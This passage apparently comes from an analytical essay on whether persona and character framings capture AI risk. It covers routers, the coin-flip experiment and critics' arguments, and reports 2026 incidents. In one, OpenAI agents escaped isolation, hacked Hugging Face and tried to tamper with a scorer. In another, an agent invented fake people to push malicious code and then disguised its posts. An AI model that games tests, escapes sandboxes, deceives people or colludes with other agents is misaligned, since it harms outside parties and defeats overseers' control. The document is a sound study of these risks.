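A further experiment goes against one of the persona selection model's predictions. Marks and colleagues argue that developers can shape the Assistant by teaching the model facts about it. They cite a model trained on many statements that an AI called Pangolin responds in German. When told to be Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had never been shown an example. By the same reasoning, teaching a model that reward hacking is compatible with being a good assistant should protect it against emergent misalignment when it learns to hack. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tests this with synthetic documents. The trained model stated the belief when questioned, kept to it in debate and under hostile prompting, and described its own reward hacking more favourably. Yet the belief did not protect it against emergent misalignment, whereas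 ordinary inoculation prompts reduced misalignment to about the level of models that had never learned to hack. Evidently, what a model states about its character can differ from whatever controls how further training changes it.

### Shoggoths, routers and operating systems

Even if a model has a character, something else in the model might have goals of its own. In a simulation, Claude Opus 4.6 ran a business with instructions to maximise profit. It fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations to reduce its costs. The Assistant may have taken on the role of a ruthless businessman, or training may have produced a drive towards profit that belonged to no character. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their account is and describe a range of possibilities.

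The shoggoth view, named after a tentacled monster from horror fiction, is at one end of the range of views. On this view, the language model itself is an agent with its own, possibly alien, goals, and the Assistant is a mask it wears only as long as that suits those goals. If so, someone could know everything about the Assistant and still fail to predict what the system would do in an unusual situation.

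On the strongest version of this view, the language model is like an operating system that runs a simulation, and the Assistant is a person inside it. The simulation itself has no goals, and only the characters in it plan or want anything. If this is right, making an AI assistant safe only requires giving the Assistant good intentions.

The router lies in between. Here, post-training builds a simple mechanism that chooses which character to present, and this mechanism can pursue a goal that none of the characters has. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot to keep people talking for as long as possible. The model could learn to do the following:

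1. Keep a collection of characters with different personalities and interests.
2. Continually estimate how likely it is that the user is getting bored.
3. Switch to another character when that probability gets too high.

One character might love astronomy and another might like to gossip, and neither would care how long the user stays. The system as a whole would still search for characters that keep the user there, but an investigator who examined each character's intentions would find nothing wrong.

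Deception can work the same way. Marks and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a character who lies about the Olympics, or it could switch, whenever the subject comes up, to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020. The second character would be telling the truth as he knows it, so a tool for detecting lying characters might well miss the deception.

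Marks and colleagues think a router would be much less sophisticated than its characters, might stop working in situations far from its training, and would probably have a goal that is easy to guess from the reward that produced it. They also think the system would still be playing some character at every moment. These limits would be reassuring if they held, but they come from how Marks and colleagues define a router, not from observing one. A goal that is easy to guess can also be dangerous, as with profit or engagement.

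### The coin that came up heads

An experiment by Marks and colleagues helps narrow the range of views. They wrote a message in the user's voice that offered Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip. Heads meant working out the chance of rolling a seven with two dice, a task the model tends to prefer. Tails meant writing a program to calculate how best to poison a city's water supply, a task it strongly tends to avoid. The message broke off at the words "it came up", and the model had to continue it.

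A neutral predictor of text should treat the two outcomes as about equally likely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. To check for a bias towards the word "heads", the researchers paired each of five preferred tasks with each of five disliked ones and tried both ways of assigning the tasks to heads and tails, which made 50 versions. The model generally favoured whichever outcome led to the preferred task. The base model from which Anthropic made Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically gave each outcome a probability of about 50%.

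This counts strongly against the strictest form of the operating system view, that a post-trained model is still purely a predictor of text. The model was writing the user's part, which it had rarely been trained to do, but the Assistant's preferences still affected the text. They also affected text outside dialogue. When the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 only the beginning of a document on how to make anthrax, it always changed the subject.

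The coin flip does not show where the preferences are. The language model may have absorbed the Assistant's preferences as its own, as on the shoggoth view. It may instead have learned to tell stories that turn out as the Assistant would like. Or the Assistant's traits may have leaked into every character the model plays, in which case a looser form of the operating system view would still hold. The researchers also see evidence against a strong version of the shoggoth view, because outside chat transcripts their models usually continue text much as base models do and show no sign of consistent goals.

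### Sensors, genomes and factories

Networks can learn to pursue goals from scratch, as the ones that play Go did. Marks and colleagues give two reasons to think that language models mostly don't, and that characters usually drive their behaviour instead.

Post-training may add little that is fundamentally new. A base model has been trained on both good and bad code and can write either, so post-training mainly makes it write the good kind. If most of what the finished model does comes from the base model, its ways of pursuing goals presumably do too, and the base model learned those from text about people. The evidence is mixed. Researchers have found that language models struggle to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their training text, but also that small models can apparently learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch.

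Adapting an existing ability is also easier than building a new one. Bats, whales and humans all have forelimbs built on the same bones because evolution adapts what it has. Training may likewise adapt a model's existing ability to simulate people. On this account, that ability fits the training very well, because developers train assistants to converse as a helpful and knowledgeable person would, not to produce strange strings that control robotic arms.

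Marks and colleagues accept that both reasons depend on how developers train their models. A model trained with much more reinforcement learning has more opportunity to learn goals that don't come from any character. Playing a person may also no longer be an easy way to do well when a model works with industrial sensors or genomic data, or controls factories directly. No human has perceived the world through 10,000 pressure gauges, so human characters offer little guidance on what to do with such input.

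They also see a possible effect in the other direction. Each generation of models learns from text about earlier AI systems, so the idea of an AI assistant gets richer, and future models could draw on it even in unfamiliar work. In their experience, the large growth in post-training during 2025 had not made the persona selection model a worse predictor. This is an unmeasured impression from people who work mostly with one family of assistants.

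The concession matters because the persona selection model's proponents expect it to be weakest for the kind of system that worries critics, such as AI in infrastructure. Still, their account could hold for a language model that controls a factory by writing commands and fail for a model trained on raw sensor readings.

### Character without a personality

A looser definition of character can cover more systems. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Case for Model Persona Research*, for example, defines personas as "collections of correlated propensities". The research group expects human intuitions to be useful for now but allows that some personas may be specific to AI. It also says its programme could fail if strong enough optimisation produces certain tendencies, such as seeking resources, whatever character a model began with, or if very capable systems have alien personas that human intuition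 can't grasp.

MacAskill and Davidson (2026) go further in *The importance of AI character*, written for Forethought, a research organisation. They define character as "a set of stable behavioural dispositions" that shapes how an agent handles ethically significant situations involving choice, ambiguity or conflicting considerations. Character in this sense need not resemble a human personality, and a system that rigidly followed a list of rules would have a character too. Their definition also covers the software around a model, such as its system prompt and output filters, and groups of AI systems that work together as one.

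Several of their examples involve little or no conversation. In one, an AI that manages logistics for a multinational company notices someone ordering DNA samples and laboratory equipment from different suppliers to the same address. The buyer belongs to a doomsday cult and wants to make a biological weapon. An AI trained just to do its job does nothing, while one trained to be a good citizen contacts the authorities. In another example, a general who is planning a coup tells the AI in charge of building up a new regiment to make the regiment loyal to him alone. One AI complies because nothing in its rules forbids it, and another refuses and reports him.

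Some people who write about character think about more than chatbots. MacAskill and Davidson also argue that character could affect whether AI systems seize power. A developer might find it easier to instil a dislike of holding power than a very specific goal, and an AI with the wrong goals might still cooperate if it were very averse to risk.

They take seriously the objection that none of this will matter because other forces will determine how AI behaves. Companies compete for customers, and armies may demand systems that never refuse an order. Users who dislike a model's character can rewrite its instructions, split a task into innocent-looking pieces, or fine-tune the model. MacAskill and Davidson have four replies:

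- Competition leaves room for choice. Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok already differ in character, and there may be only a handful of leading companies when it matters most. People who give an AI a task also often don't know exactly what they want.
- Some changes cost almost nothing and could do a lot of good. Constitutional crises are rare, so the market puts little pressure on how an AI behaves in one.
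- Early choices affect later ones. If people get used to AI that refuses to help with unethical plans, they may come to expect it, and companies and regulators may respond to that.
- Governments will eventually make demands about how powerful AI behaves. Working out acceptable terms beforehand could prevent a chaotic struggle over whose side the AI is on.

These replies make a good case that developers have real choices, but they are less persuasive for the systems that most worry critics. MacAskill and Davidson grant that character matters less when a task has an objectively correct output that someone can check, and a lot of cyber and engineering work is like this. For example, someone can check whether an exploit opens a server. But character could still matter a great deal in how an agent gets to the right answer. An agent that has to break into a test server can stay within the limits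 of the test or attack whatever else it can reach, and checking only whether it got in wouldn't show which it did.

### An answer or a stretched word?

A broad enough definition of character makes the charge of neglect easy to avoid, because almost any system that behaves consistently has stable dispositions. A program that sets petrol prices may be disposed to raise them when its rivals do, and since this affects people who need petrol, one could say that it has a greedy character. MacAskill and Davidson's definition sets some limits by referring to ethically significant situations that involve choice or conflicting considerations. But they don't say whether a system must represent the ethical considerations or merely affect things that people care about. If merely affecting those things is enough, the definition covers almost every dangerous system.

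But "character matters" then means little more than "it matters how AI systems behave", which no critic denies. The persona selection model was interesting because it made a much riskier claim, that an AI model learns bundles of traits from text about people, so someone who knows one trait can predict others. This is why a model's insecure code can be evidence about whether it will praise dictators. It is also why Marks and colleagues recommend adding stories about admirable AI to the training text and hope to find dangerous motives inside a model by looking for familiar ones such as ambition or resentment.

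None of this automatically applies to a system that has dispositions but no human characters to draw on. Good stories won't improve a pricing program that cannot read, for example. To predict what it will do in a shortage, its designers need to examine its objective and test it rather than ask what sort of person raises prices.

MacAskill and Davidson ask which dispositions developers should choose, and the wider definition suits that question, which is a sensible one to ask about a logistics system whether or not it has a personality. They offer no theory of how those dispositions arise or spread. It would be a mistake to combine their broad definition with the evidence for the persona selection model, because that evidence comes from experiments on language models that answer questions and does not cover every machine with stable dispositions.

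Language-model agents give proponents of the character account their best answer to critics. But most of the evidence that narrow training changes a model's behaviour broadly comes from models' written answers to questions, not from their use of tools.

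## The objection that dangerous capabilities need no conversation

Critics of persona-focused framings don't have to wait for experiments on whether character carries over to tool use, because an AI system does not seem to need anyone to talk to in order to do serious damage. A program that opens the wrong valves at a chemical plant does the same damage whether or not it has a name and a friendly manner.

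### The argument in steps

Several critics have contributed parts of this objection, although they disagree about a good deal else. The whole argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To do severe harm, an AI system needs the capability to do it, access to something important (such as a computer network, a laboratory or a bank account), and either a harmful objective or a serious error.
2. A system can have all of these without a human audience.
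3. So some AI systems could do severe harm without a human audience.
4. Persona-focused framings explain harm through the personas that people meet or that models play.
5. So persona-focused framings will miss some severe harms.

"Severe" should cover more than human extinction. An essay in the Breakthrough Journal, by two longtime sceptics of predictions of environmental catastrophe, criticises a 2025 study of ways AI could wipe out humanity by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. RAND ruled out nuclear war because there are too few operable warheads to kill everyone, although such a war could still kill hundreds of millions of people. A standard that excludes nuclear war is far too strict for deciding what to worry about.

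The harmful objective also need not be the system's own. A criminal can supply it, or training can produce it by accident.

Access is the doubtful part of the second premise, because people usually have to grant it. But people grant access to software all the time without feeling anything for it. An electricity company that installs a program to balance its grid gives that program a great deal of power because the program saves money. So a critic can agree that AI gets most of its power from people and still deny that personas have much to do with it.

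The argument mostly succeeds against the relationship account. A proponent of that account could look for a persona earlier in the chain of events, such as a chatbot that persuaded an engineer to install the system, but there won't always be one.

As it stands, the argument fails against the character account, because a model can play a character when nobody is there to see it. The critic needs the stronger premise that a system can have the capability, the access and the harmful objective without any persona that shapes what it does. That premise is disputed for language-model agents.

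### Omission, distortion and diversion

The complaint that a framing "neglects" non-conversational systems can mean three different things, and each needs its own evidence.

Omission means that the framing does not mention such systems. Readers can check this in the texts, but an omission is a fault only if the missing subject falls within the text's scope. Dennett ranked counterfeit people as the most dangerous artefacts in history, so he owed his readers a comparison with AI systems that imitate nobody. The charge is much weaker against Kirk and colleagues, who present their work as a complement to technical alignment research. It is false of Marks and colleagues, who discuss game-playing networks and AI that runs factories.

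Distortion means that the framing applies a human-like model where that model fails. Researchers could test for it by choosing tasks on which a system's persona and its training reward would lead to different behaviour, and recording both predictions beforehand. For example, they could ask an agent to make a program pass its tests when no honest fix exists. A conscientious assistant would report failure, while a system that only maximised its reward would edit the tests. The researchers would also have to specify the expected persona in advance, so that nobody could explain cheating afterwards by saying that training had produced a dishonest persona.

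To show that the framing diverts effort from other systems, a critic needs figures on money, staff or political attention, and some reason to think that the effort would otherwise have gone to those systems.

Work that leaves out non-conversational AI does not necessarily draw effort away from it. A clinical psychologist who studies companion chatbots would probably not have studied attacks on power grids instead, so her work does not reduce research on those attacks. By contrast, a foundation could devote a chapter of its strategy to cyber agents and still spend its entire budget on chatbots. A distorted picture of an AI system can also sometimes direct effort to the right place. For example, someone who wrongly imagines a grid controller as a resentful servant may still install a good emergency switch.

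### Too much chat

Ghosh and colleagues come closest to making the charge of omission, but they direct it at the technology industry and the public, not at people who write about AI risk. They argue that the success of chatbots has narrowed the common picture of AI, drawn in money and talent, and made alternatives harder to obtain. They also reject language that presents AI systems as agents that "help" or "collaborate", and prefer to speak of people using tools.

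However, they regard AI that doesn't talk as safer. In an appendix, they rate how strongly five classes of AI system are linked to nine types of harm, from lost skills to environmental damage. They rate general-purpose chatbots as strongly linked to all nine. For task-specific AI, they consider three types largely irrelevant (loss of agency, relational harm, and new abuses such as deepfakes) and the other six only partly relevant. Their recommendations include robots that open doors for disabled people, sliders and simulations in place of a text box, and AI that works inside existing software and returns results people can inspect.

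These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and the nine types of harm do not include cyberattacks, sabotage or industrial accidents. The examples of task-specific AI are systems that predict protein structures and the weather, and autonomous agents have no class of their own. So a critic of the focus on personas cannot cite Ghosh and colleagues as evidence that non-conversational AI is dangerous, but their ratings don't show that it is safe either.

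Ghosh and colleagues also suggest that non-conversational systems avoid the opacity of language models by design, which is doubtful because AlphaFold is also a large neural network, and its inner workings are no easier to understand. Non-conversational systems may even get less scrutiny, because users can't report strange conversations with a component inside a power station.

### Capabilities without consciousness

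The essay in the Breakthrough Journal argues more directly that AI can be dangerous without being anything like a person. Its writers, who claim no special expertise in AI, doubt that AI systems are close to consciousness or to acting on motives of their own. But they think governments and criminals could do great harm with them, because "software need not be autonomous, much less self aware, to do terrible damage".

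They make a version of the distortion charge, arguing that researchers who talk about AI civilisations or the desires of models make it easy for sceptics to mock the language and dismiss the risk. They offer a plainer explanation of how OpenAI's agents came to hack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in 2026. During training, some cheating went undetected and earned a reward, which reinforced both the cheating and the cover-up. OpenAI then switched off safeguards that it uses in its commercial products and gave the agents almost unlimited computing power and a poorly secured test environment. Given impossible tasks, the agents used the methods that had earned rewards in training.

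This explanation mentions no persona and may well be right, but it conflicts with the character account less than it seems to. According to the same source, the agents used human-like tactics because they had learned from material made by humans. As with emergent misalignment, an agent rewarded for cheating might become a cheat and not just learn a set of tricks. We can't tell from the break-in alone which happened.

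Other parts of the essay are weaker. The writers call the idea of misalignment incoherent because people apply it both to a model that obeys a request to make a bioweapon and to one that disobeys by hacking a website. But a bank clerk can fail by opening the vault for a robber or by stealing from the till, and that doesn't make the idea of a bad clerk incoherent. The writers also find it reassuring that the high-profile incidents all involved models under training or testing, and they compare such tests to flights that push a prototype aircraft to its limits. But by their own account, the agents hacked into outside databases, so the effects were not confined to the tests.

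### Search that stops at nothing

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gives the best argument for the stronger premise, that a dangerous system needs no persona. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he predicts that artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people, will lie, cheat and steal whenever this is useful, and will not care whether anyone lives or dies, unless somebody invents a way to prevent this.

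Byrnes starts by asking how any AI that could run innovative companies for years or invent new sciences would find the right actions, since actions chosen at random would never achieve such things. He thinks only two answers work in practice.

One is imitation, in which developers train a system to predict what a skilled human would do, and the system then does it. Byrnes believes that language models get almost all their abilities this way. They are not ruthless by default, because the people they imitate mostly aren't.

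The other is what he calls consequentialism, in which the system has something like desires about the future and searches for actions that will fulfil them. Reinforcement learning agents and planning programs work like this. They look for whatever scores best on their objective and give no weight to anything the objective leaves out.

A hypothetical calculation shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a system has to make a man happy, and its score is the probability that it succeeds. Honest help would work 90% of the time, and secretly drugging him would work 99% of the time, so the search selects the drug. The developer then takes 0.5 off the score whenever someone catches the system deceiving him. If q is the probability of getting caught, the expected score for drugging him is

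0.99 − 0.5q

Honest help still scores 0.90, so the drug remains the better option whenever q is below 0.18. The developer wanted an honest system but has given it a reason to hide the drug well. As Byrnes puts it, "it's bad to lie" has become "it's bad to get caught lying". An imitator would hardly ever drug anyone, even if doing so scored very well, because skilled humans hardly ever do.

Byrnes argues that superintelligence will depend on search, however developers reach it. If language models continue to rely on imitation, he thinks they will never get far beyond what humans already know, and another kind of AI will overtake them. If developers do take language models that far, he thinks they will have to add search. In both cases, the friendly personas of current models would be a by-product of imitation and a poor guide to the systems he fears.

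The claim that language models learn almost everything by imitation is one weak point. A commenter noted that developers are using more reinforcement learning, so studies from before that change may soon be a poor guide.

Byrnes's comparison with humanity also supports the other side. People invented science and industry by pursuing goals, and he accepts that most of them are not ruthless, because evolution gave them social instincts. So a decent agent can still pursue goals this way. Byrnes denies only that anyone knows how to give an AI the equivalent of those instincts. A proponent of the character account would naturally suggest the character that a model learns from people and that developers then refine.

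The same commenter suggested that a model might acquire something like social instincts through imitation and keep them as it learned to pursue goals. Byrnes replied with a thought experiment in which someone seals millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, then opens it to see whether they have invented new sciences. Some process would have to select which new ideas the models kept, and he argues that it would have to favour ideas that achieve results. Over the centuries, what the models had learned from human text would matter less and less. He does not think current language models could make this kind of progress.

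This is a good reason to worry that character would fade over a very long period of independent learning, but a much weaker reason to expect it to fade in an agent that spends one night probing a network. Byrnes says that his camp's extra pessimism does not come from current language models, and he is happy for ruthless programs to play chess or design chips.

### Characters beyond human ability

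In *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* (2026), Bostock accepts the persona selection model as roughly true but argues that it will fail as a safety plan. Bostock agrees that character training seems to work for current AI. But a base model's training data contains no real example of a superintelligent AI, so if developers use reinforcement learning to push the model past human ability, it will have to extrapolate how its character would behave.

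Bostock imagines a robot that is trying to make coffee, but a baby is between it and the coffee machine. A model that reasons before it acts can generate several plans and choose one. A friendly character would be unlikely to think of kicking the baby out of the way, and would reject the plan if it did. Bostock then asks what a virtuous Claude would think about "plorking humanity's greenge", a deliberately meaningless phrase. A superintelligence would have to decide about things people have no concepts for, and human attitudes don't obviously settle what a good character would do in those cases.

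People who became superintelligent would face such questions too, but Bostock expects them to reach different answers because they learn differently. Nobody would choose to grow up solving endless programming and maths problems for rewards and punishments. Every learning process has an inductive bias, a tendency to generalise from limited data in some ways and not others. Bostock expects the difference in bias to give AIs different values from people's, with fatal results for humanity.

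One reader of the post replied that people who enhanced their own intelligence would also have no example of a kind superintelligence to follow, so the problem is not unique to language models. Another reply was that the motives reinforced during training would probably persist, because a model would not suddenly realise that it was superintelligent and start guessing how such a being behaves. On this view, the danger is a character that only pretends to be good until it has power. A third suggestion was to build trustworthy AIs of roughly human ability and have them research how to align superintelligence.

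The reply about persistence is plausible for a model that becomes slightly more capable, but nobody has tested it for the much larger increase in capability that worries Bostock. The proposal to stop at human-level researchers avoids that increase for a while. It also makes the character of those researchers extremely important, even if they mostly run experiments and rarely talk to anyone.

### Critics with different fears

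These critics have little in common beyond a dislike of treating AI as a person to talk to, or at least of relying on that comparison.

| Critic | Complaint about personas | Main source of danger | View of AI takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghosh and colleagues | Chat crowds out better tools | Chatbots, and the money and power behind them | Not part of their argument |
| Breakthrough Journal | Human-like language obscures the real risks | Misuse by people, and poorly controlled training and tests | Sceptical |
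| Byrnes | Human-like behaviour comes from imitation, which won't produce superintelligence | Powerful search for ways to achieve a goal | Expects disaster by default |
| Bostock | A good character won't develop as human values would | Superintelligence with the wrong values | Expects disaster unless training changes greatly |

Evidence for one of these positions may not support another. If a gang used AI to shut down a hospital's computers, this would support the Breakthrough Journal essay but would be irrelevant to whether superintelligence will be ruthless. If researchers found that heavy reinforcement learning erodes a model's character, this would support Byrnes and Bostock's argument, but the sceptics could still regard talk of takeover as fantasy.

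Some of these critics would also accuse each other of diverting attention. The writers in the Breakthrough Journal believe the fear of misaligned superintelligence has taken time and attention from the ways people might misuse AI. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2026) makes a similar complaint about "p(doom)", someone's estimate of the probability that AI will destroy humanity. Neither complaint is about personas. Byrnes, whose work is a natural target for both, says people should definitely think about AI-assisted bioterrorism and dictatorship as well. His example shows that working on one problem doesn't imply wanting others to ignore everything else.

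The four critics also give less support than one might expect to the claim that an AI can be dangerous without conversing. Ghosh and colleagues mostly see non-conversational systems as the remedy. Misuse can begin with a conversation, as when someone asks a chatbot to help plan an attack. The superintelligence that Byrnes describes might be charming in conversation, since charm would help it deceive people. He and Bostock focus on where a system's goals come from, and a system can have terrible goals whether or not it talks.

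A proponent of the relationship account could therefore accept much of these critics' claims about capabilities and goals and still maintain that a system gets access only through somebody's trust. Records of real attacks are a better test of that claim than argument. For each step an agent took, an investigator can check whether it had to convince a person or only had to find an unsecured server.

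## Whether cyber agents and automated research depend on dealing with people

Several organisations published detailed records of attacks by AI agents in 2026, so it is possible to check how far the agents depended on people. When proponents of the relationship account say that AI gets its power from people, they could mean that an agent has to persuade or deceive somebody in order to carry out an attack, or only that somebody, at some point, trusted the system with access. The second claim is much easier to defend, but it may have little to do with personas.

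### An attack on a simulated company

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A full attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that this Anthropic model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

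AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10. That version of Mythos Preview also completed a second simulated attack, on a network with industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. In February, AISI had estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. Both models did much better than that trend predicted.

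Nothing in AISI's description of these attacks involves persuading anyone. However, the simulation starts after the attacker has gained access to the network, and real intruders often get that access by tricking an employee into opening a file or giving away a password. So the test leaves out a stage where persuasion is especially useful. The simulated networks also had no defenders on watch, and the test didn't penalize the models for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, poorly defended company networks once it is inside, but can't say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

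The attack also depended on people, because AISI's staff told the model to attack and connected it to the network. The results show that a model can do the technical work alone once somebody has given it a target, but not that it would choose a target or get into a network on its own.

### How agents got into Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI did both. They broke into Hugging Face, a real company, although nobody had told them to.

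The two main accounts of what happened are a technical report from OpenAI and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 records of agents' work. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credit. OpenAI decided which dates the investigation would cover and could remove confidential information from the published version.

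OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent has to use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, because the specified flaw didn't give access to the flag. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other were among those 198.

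OpenAI meant to keep the agents separate from each other and from the internet. But they all fetched software from the same internal store, and agents with impossible tasks began searching it for ways to cheat. On 8 July, one agent found it could leave messages there and asked for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

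Agents used flaws in the store's software to reach the internet. On 10 July, one of them found working Hugging Face account credentials exposed online. Early the next day, the same agent discovered a flaw in how the company processed uploaded data. By that afternoon, another agent was running its own commands on Hugging Face's servers.

About 700 agents took part in the attack. OpenAI reports that in under 13 hours the agents went from controlling part of one server to administrator-level access to several groups of machines. They also downloaded four private code repositories. METR attributes about 95% of the agents to a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available.

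The agents did not need anyone's consent at the decisive steps, because the credentials were already exposed and the remaining obstacles were software faults. AI systems have therefore obtained access and computing power by technical means, which seriously weakens the claim that they must win people's trust to get them.

But the agents did not get money or control of anything that lives depended on. OpenAI also reports that the incident did not affect its customers' data. The break-in shows that agents can get into a real company without persuading anyone, but not that they could cause a catastrophe this way. OpenAI calls it an outlier caused by a rare combination of events. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal opinion by one of the investigators, calls it "a major warning shot".

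### A scorer that did not exist

The agents' motive also matters, because someone explaining their behavior through personas would look for a human audience they wanted to please or fool. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets to pass the test. OpenAI's August report also describes agents that tried to find solutions online. METR concluded instead that most of them wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

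The agents had little need for the answers by then, because within hours of the first messages they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But some had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automatic scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for getting the flag the wrong way. So these agents looked for ways to swap the target program for an easier one, falsify the record of their actions, or interfere with the scoring. They reasoned that files at Hugging Face might contain clues about how the scorer had judged earlier attempts.

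METR used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. About 60% seemed to be mainly interested in the scorer, and about 30% in solutions or records. METR did not have time to check these classifications closely, and an agent could want old records for either purpose. The disagreement with OpenAI may therefore be partly about emphasis.

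OpenAI had not set up a scorer that read the agents' records. An agent could have passed just by submitting the flag it had calculated. Hundreds of agents attacked an outside company largely because of a mistake about how a program would grade them.

This is hard to explain as a relationship with a person. The agents mostly tried to deceive a program, and METR found only rare and weak reasoning about how to avoid detection by humans. OpenAI also found little evidence of attempts to mislead human reviewers. These findings are less certain than the basic facts of the break-in because they depend on searches through a very large amount of text.

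### Agents that persuaded each other

The agents did sometimes deal with people. Several asked for access to restricted datasets, and a few got it. One chose a stolen account that looked well established because a request from it seemed more likely to succeed. Another described a malicious code change as temporary diagnostics. These deceptions might have mattered more if the technical route had failed.

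One agent found a way to send email and considered asking a dataset's owner for access. It first asked the other agents for consent. One of them objected that this would be social engineering, or manipulating people to get past security, and the first agent dropped the idea. Agents on the same message board later broke into the company anyway. METR found that ethical objections rarely changed what agents did.

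Agents put much more effort into persuading each other. Some of their experiments were likely to ruin the participating agent's chance of passing the test, so one coordinating agent assigned others to recruit volunteers. One volunteer hesitated because it still had time to work on its task. Another agent urged it to keep its promise, arguing that the result would help hundreds of others. The volunteer seems to have agreed, citing "continuity and fairness", but METR could not confirm that it went through with the experiment.

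Peer pressure, or something like it, may also have helped the attack spread. METR counted 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, and more than 90% of them joined in. One wrote in its reasoning that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

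The agents conversed constantly, but almost never with a person. Someone studying only what chatbots do to their users would have missed nearly everything that happened, though research on how language models respond to appeals to fairness or loyalty might have helped explain it. The incident is therefore clearer evidence against the relationship account than against the character account.

### Fake people on the live internet

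AISI reported another incident from the same month that fits the relationship account much better. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to an open-source software project. Anyone can propose changes to such a project, but a human maintainer decides which to accept. The agent researched the project's maintainers, invented several people, and used these fake identities to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. It also sent people messages and files to get them,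 or their AI coding assistants, to run malicious code.

The maintainer refused to approve the change, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Still, a machine posed as several humans and tried to exploit the trust people place in each other, so these were counterfeit people in almost exactly Dennett's sense.

The agent had to do this because a person controlled something it wanted. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone, and AISI believes the deception emerged as the agent looked for ways to complete a hard task. In some runs, a badly configured prompt led agents to believe they could not solve the challenge without going beyond its limits. But in others, agents crossed those limits, sometimes by deceiving people, even though they had the instructions they needed to solve it properly.

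AISI cannot yet say when the agent understood that its actions affected the real world, or how far it believed that it was in a fictional test. The maintainer would have faced the same danger either way, but if the agent thought he was part of a simulation, its willingness to lie to him is weaker evidence of how it would treat someone it recognised as real.

The agents that relied on software flaws succeeded in July and the one that relied on fake people failed, but two incidents are far too few to show which method works better. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI can out-persuade experts, but a maintainer who checks code for a living may be harder to convince than a participant in a study of political opinions. AISI warns that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse result. People can be the weakest part of a system's security or its last defense, and an agent that can't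 get past them may look for a technical route.

Together, the two incidents suggest that a persona is one tool among several for a capable agent. It will be much more useful when a person controls access to what the agent needs than when software does. The relationship account is right about cases where a person controls access, which are common in banks, laboratories and government offices. It does not follow that most dangerous systems will need to go through such people.

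### When AI does the research

A company that uses AI to improve AI could create a dangerous system before any outside user had met it. One way this could happen is as follows:

1. Researchers give a model some of the work of building its successor, such as writing code, preparing training tasks and checking results.
2. The successor is better at research, so they give it more of the work and read a smaller share of what it does.
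3. A fault in one model affects the tasks, data or tests used to build the next.
4. The next model is more capable but has a similar fault, and the company uses it to check the model after that.

This process needs people to accept the results, at least at first, but it doesn't need a user to confide in the model or an engineer to be fond of it.

OpenAI's account of the model behind the Hugging Face attack shows how a fault can develop in training. In one training task, the model had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It got into the place where the original was stored, copied the software and was rewarded. In another task, it had to make a post on a test website show a particular time, but the website had no way to set one. The model took control of the machine, changed the time directly and was rewarded again. OpenAI found that this sort of probing became more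 common during one of the training runs that produced the model.

The third step in the list is plausible, but nobody has shown that the fault spread to other models in this case. METR did not investigate whether the research model could have influenced public models indirectly, for example by producing training data for them.

There is better evidence that people can lose the ability to check the work themselves. Many of the records METR examined were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the reading, even though that model had taken part in the attack. One of the model's analyses did not make clear that a malicious code change was deceptive. When the investigators asked for a second review, another copy of the model suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying.

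METR found no specific sign that the model had lied but could not rule it out. It also says that, without AI, people could not have done a similar investigation in the time available. This is an important example of dependence on AI because it did not involve affection. The investigators openly distrusted the system but used it anyway because they had too much to read.

The same investigation shows some limits of current models as researchers. METR believes a reasonable person with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of GPT-5.6 Sol's mistakes. One copy of the model missed a large amount of data when it made a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of records. This evidence comes from one model on one unusual job, and METR thinks better prompts could have prevented some of the problems.

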